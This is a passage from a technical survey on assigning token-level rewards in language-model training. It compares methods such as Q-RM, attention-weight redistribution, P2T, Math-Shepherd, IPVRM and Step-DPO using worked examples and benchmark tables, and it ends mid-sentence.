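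The fixed offset is harder to justify. In the exact formula, $\gamma$ changes sign when the two responses are swapped, which a constant can't do. With $\gamma = 2$, the formula gives each of two identical responses a 12% chance of beating the other. The offset works as a margin, since the preferred response's average logit has to be 10 higher than the other's before the model gives the label a 50% probability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true offset differs between pairs, but found that a constant gave stable results.

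The two approximations also conflict. If $\phi$ is almost deterministic and the responses mostly contain its top choices, $Z$ nearly always equals $z$. The average of $z$ then varies between responses almost as much as the average of $Z$, which is the quantity the loss is supposed to fit. In practice, Q-RM is a Bradley–Terry model of averaged token scores with a margin, and the derivation only loosely explains what those scores mean.

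This affects the claim that the logits provide advantages. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the exact optimal policy, a token's logit minus the average logit at its prefix equals the advantage up to the scale factor $b$. Adding 5 to every logit at a prefix leaves this difference unchanged but changes the final loss. Training can therefore lower the loss by giving high scores to every token in a good response. PPO's critic can subtract an effect that depends only on the prefix, but someone looking for the lowest raw score could flag the wrong token.

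The margin also encourages Q-RM to spread credit. For the average logits of two 100-token chains to differ by 10 because of a single token, the logits at that position would have to differ by 1,000. Q-RM can much more easily separate the scores of many tokens after the chains diverge, even if most of those tokens had no effect on the result.

### What the Q-RM experiments show

For mathematics, Chen and colleagues built the preference pairs from outcome labels. Nine models answered problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and each pair combined a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 45,364 pairs for GSM8K and 94,941 for MATH. They trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then used each reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with either PPO or REINFORCE. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that has no critic, they applied each token's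 standardised Q-RM score directly.

The table gives Pass@1, the percentage of problems that the policy solves with one sampled answer, averaged over the two test sets. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 45.33%.

| Source of the reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the response | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| Attention weights | 46.72 | 45.81 |
| Implicit process reward model, cross-entropy | 47.00 | 46.70 |
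| DPO log-ratios | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Yang and colleagues, average | 48.53 | 47.08 |
| Q-RM | 52.59 | 53.28 |

Q-RM beat the outcome reward model by 5.85 points with PPO and 4.70 with REINFORCE. On GSM8K it reached the same accuracy with about a twelfth of the training samples. On MATH it also beat a step-level process reward model trained on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 31.6% to 28.2%. The two reward models also learned from different solutions, so the kind of label may not explain the whole gap.

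The reward model was more than 20 times the size of the policy it trained. Every method in the table had this advantage, but Q-RM may pass on more of the larger model's knowledge because it scores every token, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score for the whole response. Chen and colleagues also tested reward models and policies that both had 8 billion parameters. Q-RM still performed better than the outcome reward model and DPO log-ratios, so the difference in size doesn't account for the whole gain. They nevertheless recommend using a larger model for the scorer.

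Chen and colleagues did not compare Q-RM with rewards based on checking final answers directly, which DeepSeek-R1-Zero used with GRPO. They tested GRPO with rewards from the learned outcome model, and it reached 49.32%. The results therefore show that Q-RM was the best of the learned reward models they tested, but they don't show that it beats answer checking.

Q-RM's advantage was smaller outside mathematics. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, the model trained by REINFORCE with Q-RM won 29.3% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model, and the one trained with the outcome reward model won 26.4%, with standard errors of about 1.5 and 1.4 points. With PPO instead of REINFORCE, Yang and colleagues' method did slightly better than Q-RM.

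Q-RM was also worse at ranking finished responses, even though it trained the best policy. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, it chose the better response 82.2% of the time, compared with 84.7% for DPO log-ratios and 87.2% for the outcome reward model. Chen and colleagues argue that training depends more on the credit given to individual tokens than on ranking whole responses. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they measured the policy's final accuracy and not whether low scores fell on wrong steps. Later comparisons of Q-RM's scores are discussed under the methods that estimate success from each point in the chain.

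One of the paper's examples compares the two kinds of score on a GSM8K problem. The log-ratio reward gave large positive scores to line breaks in both the right and the wrong answer, but missed decisive numbers such as "$7" and "$133". Q-RM gave a high score to the correct figure 0.05 and a low score to the incorrect "$135". Both the DPO loss and the Q-RM loss would allow high scores for line breaks, because similar amounts in the two responses largely cancel, so Q-RM could make the same error. This single example doesn't show how often Q-RM finds the right token.

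### Editing a response so that the label covers less text

A comparison reveals more about individual tokens when the two responses are nearly identical. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2024) creates such pairs by having an editor improve a rejected response with as few changes as possible, then treating the edited version as preferred to the original. In one example, the editor replaces iron with aluminium in a list of the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust.

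The method takes in a poor response and an editor's corrections, and produces a reward model that scores each token. Its loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the average token reward. If the two versions have equal length and the unchanged tokens get equal rewards in both, those tokens cancel, leaving only the edits:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t\in\text{edits}} r^w_t - \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t\in\text{edits}} r^l_t\Big).$$

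The assumption of equal rewards is safe before the first edit, where the tokens and their prefixes match. After that edit, an unchanged token follows a different prefix, so its reward may need to differ. Editors also don't always preserve length. In the minerals example, the sentence about aluminium is much longer than the one it replaces.

Labels based on edits have other weaknesses. An editor who corrects the shirt solution has to change 4 to 3 and 34 to 33, and the label doesn't show how much credit each change deserves. A careless editor might correct only the 34, leaving a chain with the right answer and the wrong tax. The label would reward the answer without penalizing the mistake. The editor also needs to know how to solve the problem, whereas a judge may be able to pick the better of two answers without being able to write either.

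Xu and colleagues used Claude 2 as the editor and trained a 7-billion-parameter model. Standard PPO won 46.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model. Training the reward model on edited pairs raised this to 51.2% with one reward per response. Adding token-level rewards brought it to 51.6%, a difference well within the standard error of 1.8 points, so almost all of the gain came from the edited pairs. A Claude model also judged the comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect a preference for the editor's style.

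### Spreading one score with attention weights

Other methods keep the labels unchanged and use the internal workings of an existing reward model. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much information it draws from each token. The method takes the last layer's weights at the point where the model computes its score, averages them over the attention heads and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. Each token's reward is its weight multiplied by the final score. The method needs a finished response and a reward model that uses attention, and it adds almost no computation.

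If the reward model scores the wrong shirt solution −0.5 and places 30% of its attention on the 4 and 10% on the correct discount, the 4 receives −0.15 and the discount −0.05. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the final score. It adds that researchers dispute whether attention explains a model's output at all, and that earlier layers may have done much of the relevant computation.

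The sign of a token's credit isn't meaningful, because adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged but gives the mistaken 4 a credit of +2.85.

Chan and colleagues' method preserves the best policy because the shares sum to 1, so redistributing a score doesn't change a response's total. They argue instead that the method is potential-based shaping, but their potential for a prefix depends on the score and attention weights of the finished response, so it isn't a function of the prefix unless the continuation is fixed. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training on several tasks. Chen and colleagues found that attention weights did no better than a single score on mathematics. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate with attention weights was slightly higher under PPO (25.6% against 24.5%) and slightly lower under REINFORCE (24.9% against 26.4%), but these differences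 were about the size of the standard errors.

### Testing what happens without a token

Removing a token and scoring the response again is a more direct test. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, do this with a process reward model. Their method, P2T, measures the influence of token $i$ as the change in a step's score when a neutral null token takes its place. They use the model's padding token, which almost never appears within a response. Scoring a step again for each of its tokens would be slow, so they use a linear approximation that covers all of them in one forward and one backward pass:

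$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i}R \cdot (e_i - e_{\text{null}}),$$

where $e_i$ is the vector that represents the token inside the reward model and $R$ is the step's score. The token's reward is

$$R_i = R + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\,R, \qquad \eta = 0.5.$$

Taking absolute values discards the direction of each token's influence. Suppose a step scores −1 and contains a correct number, 30, which raises the score by 0.2, and an incorrect number, 4, which lowers it by 0.6. No other token has any influence. The 4 receives −1.375, but the 30 receives −1.125, a heavier penalty than the −1 given to tokens with no influence. Wu and colleagues tried a version that kept the sign, but its average accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 53.8% for the unsigned version. They suspect that an imbalance between positive and negative terms within each step caused the difference, and they leave a better use of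 the sign to future work.

P2T needs a trained process reward model and doesn't learn from preference pairs. Wu and colleagues add P2T's token rewards to the advantages that GRPO computes from right-or-wrong answers. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 48.0% with answer checks alone, 50.6% when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8% when P2T divided that score within steps. The last gain is large for a small adjustment, since a token with a tenth of the influence in its step gets only 5% more reward than an irrelevant one.

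The result depends heavily on the scorer and the null token. Among the three text-only process reward models tested, the weakest gave 50.0%. Using the end-of-response marker as the null token gave 50.3%, slightly less than step scores alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that the reward model treats this marker as a sign that the response is complete, so inserting it changes the judgement for reasons unrelated to the token it replaced.

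Removal can also miss a mistake that a chain repeats. If the text gives the wrong tax twice, deleting only one of the statements may not change the score. Cao and colleagues address this with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a segment over every order in which the segments could be added to an empty response. If either statement alone lowers the score by 1 and both together also lower it by 1, removing just one has no effect, but each has a Shapley value of −0.5. Calculating exact values requires scoring every subset of segments, more than a million for 20 segments, so Cao and colleagues approximate them and group tokens into phrases or sentences for longer responses. The reward model also has to score text with gaps, which was rare in its training data.

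*RED* (2024) scores each prefix with an existing reward model and gives each token the resulting change in score as its reward. These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt. The reward model needs no retraining, but it was trained on complete responses and is used here to score incomplete ones. It might therefore give a correct chain a low score because the chain hasn't reached an answer yet.

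### Contrasting two prompts

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, get token scores from a language model without a reward model. They show it a response and ask it to write a better version, then separately ask for a worse one. Instead of generating the rewrites, they measure how likely each token of the original response is under the two prompts. If these probabilities are $p_{\text{better}}$ and $p_{\text{worse}}$, the token's score is

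$$\hat r = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{worse}}}\Big) - 0.5 = \frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{better}} + p_{\text{worse}}} - 0.5.$$

If the model gives the 4 a probability of 0.2 under the "better" prompt and 0.6 under the "worse" one, its score is −0.25. A model that can't calculate the tax may give the 4 the same probability under both prompts, for a score of zero. The "worse" prompt also specifies text that is unhelpful, incorrect, incoherent and verbose, so a harmless but wordy phrase can get a negative score. This calculation doesn't use the preference label.

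Zhou and colleagues keep the DPO loss and use the scores only in an added term, which makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The preference label still determines which response should win, so a bad token score does less damage. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 35.9% to 40.3%. Using scores from an ordinary DPO model in the same way gave 36.9%.

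*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) applies a similar contrast to training with several rewards. The method compares the model's predictions for a response with and without the information a checker uses, such as a reference answer, and applies the checker's reward mainly to tokens where the predictions differ. In one example, a database query selects the wrong column, and the method places most of the penalty there. The size of the difference doesn't show whether a token was good or bad, so the reward has to determine whether training makes the token more or less likely.

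Zhou and colleagues could not measure the accuracy of their token scores because they knew of no benchmark for token rewards. Instead, they present three short examples in which their method corrected DPO's scores, including one where DPO rewarded a wrong count of dogs. The higher win rates show that the scores helped training, but scores can do that without reliably identifying the token that caused an error.

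## Estimating the chance of success from each point in the chain

A token's advantage is the change it makes to the chance of success, so one can score tokens by estimating that chance at each point. One can estimate it by letting the model finish the chain several times from that point, or by training a network to predict the result. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from outcome labels on mathematics problems with known answers.

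### A prediction after every token

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K problems and trained an early network of this kind. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a GPT-3 model, marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time, the verifier picked one of 100 new solutions to each problem. This raised accuracy about as much as making the language model 30 times larger.

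One version of the verifier predicted the final mark once, after reading the whole solution. Another, which Cobbe and colleagues describe as a token-level value function, predicted it after every token. Predicting the mark from an unfinished solution is harder, and the token-level verifier learned more slowly at first. It eventually chose better solutions than the whole-solution verifier, which soon overfitted its training data. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that predicting throughout the solution pushes the network to judge the reasoning instead of just memorising final answers.

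A small verifier worked well on solutions from a much larger model, which suggests that it often relied on rough cues instead of checking the work. Accuracy fell once the verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from.

Cobbe and colleagues also wrote that language models could not correct their own errors, so a solution that went wrong soon became unrecoverable. For such a model, the first large drop in value marks the first error. This does not hold for models that go back and fix their mistakes.

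### Eight endings for every step

A network trained this way learns from only one ending per sampled solution. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated the chance of success more directly. They cut solutions after each step, had a 7-billion-parameter model finish each partial solution eight times, and compared the final answers with the known correct answer. Their soft estimate for a step is the share of endings that reach the correct answer, while their hard estimate marks the step as good if at least one ending does.

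The shirt example shows how much error eight endings leave.

| Text so far | True chance of success | Standard error of the soft estimate | Chance that the hard estimate is "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… and the tax is" | 0.80 | 0.14 | over 99.9% |
| "… and the tax is 3" | 0.98 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |
| "… and the tax is 4" | 0.10 | 0.11 | 57% |

A token's advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so it carries the errors of both. For the 4, the soft estimate gives −0.70 with a standard error of 0.18, which is enough to catch the mistake. For the 3, it gives +0.18 with a standard error of 0.15, so it is hard to tell whether the token helped. The hard estimate misses the mistake at the 4 more often than not, because one repair in eight tries is enough for a good mark. A stronger model makes this worse. If it repaired the mistake half the time, the 4 would get a good mark in 99.6%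 of cases.

Wang, Li and colleagues nevertheless trained on the hard labels, because these fit a standard language-modelling setup. They used about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Using the resulting process reward model to choose among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave correct answers to 44.5% of the MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. On GSM8K the gap over the outcome reward model was smaller, 93.2% against 91.8%.

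The step scores also helped in training. Wang, Li and colleagues ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a reward at the end of each step, which raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. When they instead used one reward per solution from the outcome reward model, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

Sampling completions from every token takes too much compute. With eight completions per token, a 10,000-token chain needs 80,000 completions. If these average 5,000 tokens each, the model must generate 400 million tokens to label a single chain.

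### Labelling every prefix with the final result

A finished chain already supplies one free ending for each of its prefixes, namely the rest of the chain. If a prefix has an 80% chance of success, that ending is right 80% of the time, so the final mark equals the value on average. It is a very noisy estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.40 where eight endings have a standard error of 0.14. A network can still learn from it. If a prefix succeeds with probability $p$ and the network predicts $u$, the average cross-entropy loss is

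$$-p\log u - (1-p)\log(1-u),$$

which is smallest at $u = p$. A network that sees many similar prefixes with different endings therefore learns their average rate of success.

Every prefix of a chain is labeled 1 if the chain's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a prefix that ends in a mistake can still get a 1. For example, a chain that writes 4, corrects it and answers 33 gives a 1 to the prefix ending in 4. Nine other chains with the same prefix give it a 0, so the average is 0.10. The labels within a chain aren't independent. A chain of 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 labels, but they all copy the same outcome and together contain at most one bit of information.

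Gao and colleagues apply this idea to log-ratios in their implicit prefix-value reward model, IPVRM. They argue that earlier log-ratio models have a mismatch between training and use. The loss constrains only the total over a finished response, but users then read off scores for parts of it. IPVRM keeps the log-ratio and changes what the loss applies to. Let $q_t$ be the running total of log-ratio rewards after $t$ tokens, and let $v_t$ be its average per token:

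$$v_t = \frac{q_t}{t} = \frac{b}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

The loss for a chain of $T$ tokens averages a separate term for each prefix:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(v_t - m) & \text{if the final answer is right,}\\ -\log\sigma(-v_t - m) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Dividing by $t$ stops the score from growing just because the chain is longer. The target score is above $m$ for successful chains and below $-m$ for failed ones, where $m$ is the margin. Gao and colleagues use $b = 10$ and $m = 5$. Removing the margin lowered performance on both finding errors and picking solutions by about two points.

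$\sigma(v_t)$ would estimate the chance of success if there were no margin and the chains were an unfiltered sample. But Gao and colleagues balanced the training data by sampling five solutions per prompt, keeping prompts with mixed results, and using one right and one wrong solution from each. In the shirt example, balancing turns the chances 0.80, 0.98 and 0.10 into 0.50, 0.92 and 0.03. It subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every prefix, which changes the probabilities but preserves their order within a prompt. Gao and colleagues accordingly treat the score as a way to separate good prefixes from bad ones, and don't claim that it is a calibrated probability.

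The log-ratio form also limits how high IPVRM can score long prefixes. Over chains that the reference model writes, $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ averages exactly 1, so at most 5% of prefixes can be more than 20 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. At 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 20 gives $v_t = 10\ln(20)/1{,}000 \approx 0.03$, and $\sigma(0.03)$ is only 0.51. At least 95% of these prefixes therefore score no higher than about 0.51, even if nearly all of the chains are bound to succeed. On long chains like those it trains on, IPVRM can separate good from bad mainly by lowering the scores of the bad ones.

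### What the difference between two values measures

IPVRM scores a token by the change in the running total, $q_t - q_{t-1}$. This is $b$ times the log-ratio of that token, the same formula as in DPO, so any improvement has to come from the training. The loss, however, acts on the average $v_t$, and the two are related by

$$q_t - q_{t-1} = v_t + (t-1)(v_t - v_{t-1}).$$

The first term is the level of the score, and the second is the change in the score multiplied by the position. A chain that stays at an 80% chance of success has $v_t = 1.39$ throughout, so each of its tokens gets +1.39 even though none of them changed the chance of success. When training a policy, Gao and colleagues subtract the average across all responses to a prompt, which removes part of this effect.

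The averaging also makes the score slow to change. Suppose the tax figure is the 101st token. For the 4 to move the score from 80% to 10% at once, the trained model would have to assign it a probability about $4\times 10^{15}$ times lower than the reference model does. At the 10,001st token, the exponent would be about 100 times as large. A network will not learn such extreme ratios from these labels, so the drop has to spread over many later tokens.

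To check the differences against real outcomes, Gao and colleagues cut solutions to MATH problems at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens at each, and let the model finish once from each of the 2,500 resulting prefixes. The size of the accumulated prefix score predicted success moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The one-token differences had a correlation of only 0.02 with success, no larger than the standard error for a sample of that size. The test doesn't show that the differences are worthless, because even a perfect advantage would correlate weakly with a single result if most tokens matter little. Gao and colleagues conclude that the differences are a local training signal, not an estimate of the token's long-run effect.

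### If the labels were preferences

One could apply the same loss to preference labels, with a 1 on every prefix of the preferred response and a 0 on every prefix of the rejected one. The target would then be the chance that a chain continued from a given prefix is preferred to the other response in the pair. This chance depends on the other response as well as the prefix. If every completion of a prefix scores 1.5, then under the Bradley–Terry model it is preferred 88% of the time to a response scoring −0.5, 50% of the time to one scoring 1.5, and 12% of the time to one scoring 3.5.

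If both responses come from the same model, the value of the bare prompt is 50% by symmetry, however hard the problem is. The better of two wrong solutions would also get a 1 on all its prefixes, including those containing its mistakes. Differences between prefixes could still show which continuations tend to win, as long as the competing responses come from the same source. But a rising value would mean that a chain is becoming more likely to beat a typical response, which can happen even as it leads to a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues tested only tasks with automatic checks, and they note that subjective tasks would require a frozen reward model or human evaluation.

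### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first mistake in step-by-step solutions written by various language models. The problems come from four mathematics datasets of increasing difficulty: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) describes the F1 score as the harmonic mean of two accuracies, $2ac/(a+c)$. Here $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer identifies the exact first error, and $c$ is the share of flawless solutions it accepts. A scorer that never flags an error gets zero, and one with accuracies of 30% and 60% gets 40%.

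Gao and colleagues compared five scorers, each built on four small language models. The table gives F1 averaged over the four datasets.

| Scorer | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Q-RM | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| EndoRM | 30.6 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO log-ratios | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Implicit process reward model | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |

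EndoRM takes its token rewards from an ordinary fine-tuned model without training a reward model. The other scorers learned from right and wrong solutions sampled from the fine-tuned models.

IPVRM came first overall on all four models, but it led Q-RM by less than a point on three of them. On Qwen3-0.6B, Q-RM was better on the two hardest datasets and IPVRM on the two easier ones. The two methods share authors, so this is not an independent test of either. IPVRM led the log-ratio scorers by more than 11 points on the smallest Qwen model and by about 3 on the largest. Whole-response training may be less of a disadvantage for larger models, but two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

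Part of the difficulty with ProcessBench comes from format. The scorers were trained on solutions that divide the reasoning into tagged actions such as "assess", "advance" and "verify", but ProcessBench solutions don't have these tags. When the scorers picked among solutions in the familiar format, their results were much closer to each other. On Qwen3-8B, IPVRM chose a correct solution 46.8% of the time, Q-RM 47.3%, and each of the two log-ratio scorers 46.7%. The ProcessBench results therefore reflect both how well a scorer finds errors and how well it handles an unfamiliar format.

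The F1 figures for the log-ratio models, including IPVRM, use only the log-ratios of the tokens within a step. Scoring the whole prefix, as earlier work did, lowered IPVRM's F1 on Qwen3-0.6B from 39.1 to 32.1, still above the DPO scorer's 23.2 and the implicit process reward model's 23.8. So training on prefixes did help, but the best results came from scoring the step alone, which the loss never trains directly.

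Gao and colleagues also varied how much each position counts in the loss. On Qwen3-0.6B, weighting early prefixes more heavily raised F1 from 39.1 to 40.1, and weighting late ones more heavily lowered it to 37.2. The order reversed for choosing among finished solutions to MATH problems, where late weighting scored 46.5%, equal weighting 45.2% and early weighting 43.1%. The smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Near the end of a chain, the result is nearly settled and the answer is often visible, so a network can predict whether the solution will be marked correct without having learned where the reasoning went wrong.

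A scorer can estimate value well and still get a low F1. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that some process reward models estimate the chance of eventual success and others the correctness of each step, and ProcessBench tests only the second. If a model corrects the wrong tax figure nine times in ten, the estimated value should fall only slightly at the 4, so a scorer that estimates value accurately may miss the error.

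### Training a policy on the values

Gao and colleagues then used IPVRM to train the language models. In the simpler version, each token's advantage is GRPO's usual one, based on answer checks, plus a term that accumulates IPVRM's differences over the rest of the chain. The second version, distribution-level reinforcement learning (DistRL), also updates tokens that the policy gave a probability of at least 10% but did not write. IPVRM can score these without generating new text, since one pass through the network gives the probability of every possible next token.

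The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight samples per problem.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| GRPO, answer checks only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| GRPO with DPO log-ratios | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| REINFORCE with Q-RM | 13.7 | 33.4 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
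| GRPO with IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| DistRL with IPVRM | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

Adding IPVRM to answer checks improved the Qwen models by 1.8 and 2.8 points but barely improved the Llama models. DistRL added another 0.1 to 1.4 points. That gain is understandably small, because on average only 1.33 tokens per position passed the 10% threshold, so most positions had no real alternative token.

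Q-RM nearly matched IPVRM at finding errors but trained much weaker policies. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, because Q-RM ran with a different algorithm and its scores stayed fixed, while Gao and colleagues kept retraining IPVRM on fresh samples. With a simple version of this retraining, the reward model's accuracy soon fell towards chance and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. On easy prompts almost every sample is right, so the labels are badly unbalanced. Gao and colleagues corrected for each prompt's success rate and gave more weight to the rarer result, which raised the final average on Qwen3-0.6B from 15.4% to 16.7%.

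### Assuming that one bad step spoils the chain

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) estimates correctness from the same outcome labels under a different assumption, that a chain is right only if every step is right. This makes the task a case of multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups and a group is positive if at least one member is. Here the group is the chain, its members are the prefixes, and "positive" means "contains an error". Medical image analysis has the same structure when a pathologist labels a whole slide as diseased and a network has to find the diseased region.

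The natural method predicts an error probability $p_t$ for each prefix and takes the largest as the prediction for the chain. Jia, Fang and colleagues tried this and found that the network soon turned into an outcome reward model. The last prefix contains the whole chain, so the network could fit every label from that prefix alone and output a meaningless constant for all the others. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average,

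$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}},$$

in which every prefix keeps some weight and suspicious ones get more. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the formula approaches the maximum, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches a plain average. They prove that for small enough $\alpha$ the true error labels are the unique minimum of the expected loss, provided that correct prefixes don't turn up in wrong chains vastly more often than in right ones.

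Their main experiments used $\alpha = 1$, which is fairly large. If the only error in a ten-step chain is in the last step, a perfect scorer gives 0 to the first nine prefixes and 1 to the last. The formula then predicts an error with probability $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$, so a scorer that also flags earlier steps gets a lower loss than the perfect one. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the probability would be 0.94, but it would fall to 0.60 for a similar 100-step chain, so longer chains need a smaller $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is very small, though, nearly all the weight goes to one prefix, and the scorer learns too little from the others.

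On ProcessBench, the method averaged 37.6 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The next best methods reached 30.9 and 38.1, and a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd reached 21.8 and 27.8. Jia, Fang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by its score on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so that part isn't a fair test and the method made some use of step labels. Excluding the MATH part reduces the lead on the Qwen model from 2 points to 1. The method also scored below other methods on the two hardest datasets with that model.

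In another experiment, they reduced the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues to a single label for whether each solution contained any error, and trained a scorer on those labels. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it came close to a scorer trained on all the step labels. A reliable label for whether a chain contains an error may therefore be almost enough to learn where the error is. Final answers don't provide such a label, because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. The assumption also breaks down when a chain repairs its own mistake, because the answer is right but the wrong step is still there.

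Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, make a similar assumption but also use labels for the position of the first error. Their network predicts $h_t$, the chance that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step did. The chance that the chain is still sound after $t$ steps is then

$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k),$$

and each step earns a reward of $\log(1-h_t)$. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the predicted chance of success, so scores for different problems are on one scale. In one test on MATH problems with 128 candidates, choosing by $S_t$ at the last step gave 56.6% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary process reward model and 49.2% for an outcome reward model. Since $h_t$ is never negative, no step can raise $S_t$, so a correction earns no credit for rescuing the chain.

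### Pairs that share a beginning

Researchers can also focus a preference pair on one point by giving both responses the same beginning, because the rewards for the shared part cancel. Step-DPO (Lai et al., 2024) relies on this. A person or a stronger model finds the first wrong step in a solution, the method keeps the correct steps before it, and the language model writes a correct replacement. The DPO loss then compares only the two versions of that step.

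In the shirt example, the pair would be "the tax is 3" and "the tax is 4" after the same opening, so the label would apply to the token that determines whether the step is correct. In a longer step, the label would still apply to every token after the two versions diverge. Most of the information in the preference label comes from whoever located the error.

A model can also replace the judge by finishing both chains, with the preference decided by checking the answers. Suppose it writes one ending after the 3 and one after the 4, and the pair counts only if exactly one ending is right. The chain with the 3 wins with probability $0.98\times 0.90 = 0.882$, and the chain with the 4 wins with probability $0.02\times 0.10 = 0.002$. About 99.8% of the usable pairs therefore favour the 3, so a handful of labels would be enough to show which is better. The method works this well only because the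 choice between 3 and 4 changes the chance of success so much.

### How much one token changes the outcome

Choices as decisive as the tax figure may be rare. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured what happens when a reasoning model picks one plausible token instead of another. They took one solution to each of 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solves some of the time. In each solution, they chose a position where the model was especially unsure of the next token. They then tried every token with a probability of at least 1%, about five per position, and had the model finish the solution 128 times from each, for a total of 347,520 completions.

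The estimated success rates of the best and worst candidates at a position differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by more than 14.1 points at one position in ten. Sampling error alone could produce gaps of that size. If five candidates all had a true success rate of 50%, their highest and lowest estimates, each from 128 endings, would differ by about 10 points on average. At a true rate of 90%, they would differ by about 6. Many of the measured gaps may therefore be noise, and the true gaps are probably smaller.

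The model's internal activity provides better evidence that some differences are real. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a candidate's relative value from the network's activations just after it processes the token. They tested the probes on held-out problems. For pairs of candidates at least 8 points apart, the best probe had an AUC of 58.7%, compared with 50.9% for the model's own token probabilities and about 50% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The 58.7% is somewhat optimistic because they picked the best of many probes, and the signal is weak in any case. Choosing the candidate the probe ranked highest gave a success rate 3.2 points lower on average than choosing the best candidate, while choosing at random gave one 3.6 points lower.

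Small advantages may still add up over a chain. Yang, Wang and colleagues fitted a probe on 400 of the 500 problems. On the other 100, they used it to choose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions per solution, then measured how often the model succeeded from there. The success rate was 54.5%, against 50.2% for ordinary sampling, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.6 to 8.3 points. Choosing at random among the plausible candidates gave 51.8%, so part of the improvement may not come from the probe.

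Differences this small are hard to learn from comparisons, even between chains that share a beginning. If one token leads to success 57% of the time and the alternative 50%, then 43% of the usable pairs favour the worse token. For a single choice in a single chain, it takes about 200 usable pairs, or 400 pairs in all, before the better token's lead is twice its standard error.

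## Using token rewards to train a model and to guide its output

A single token's advantage is often too small to measure reliably, but a training method can use many thousands of rough scores at once. The scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning or as weights on the tokens of a preference pair. They can also adjust a trained model's next-token probabilities as it generates text. How the method adds up the scores matters about as much as where they come from.

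### From token scores to an advantage

Reinforcement learning usually combines a score for each token, a reward for the finished response and a penalty for leaving the reference model. If $\hat r_k$ is the score of token $k$ and $R$ is the final reward, the estimated advantage of token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens is

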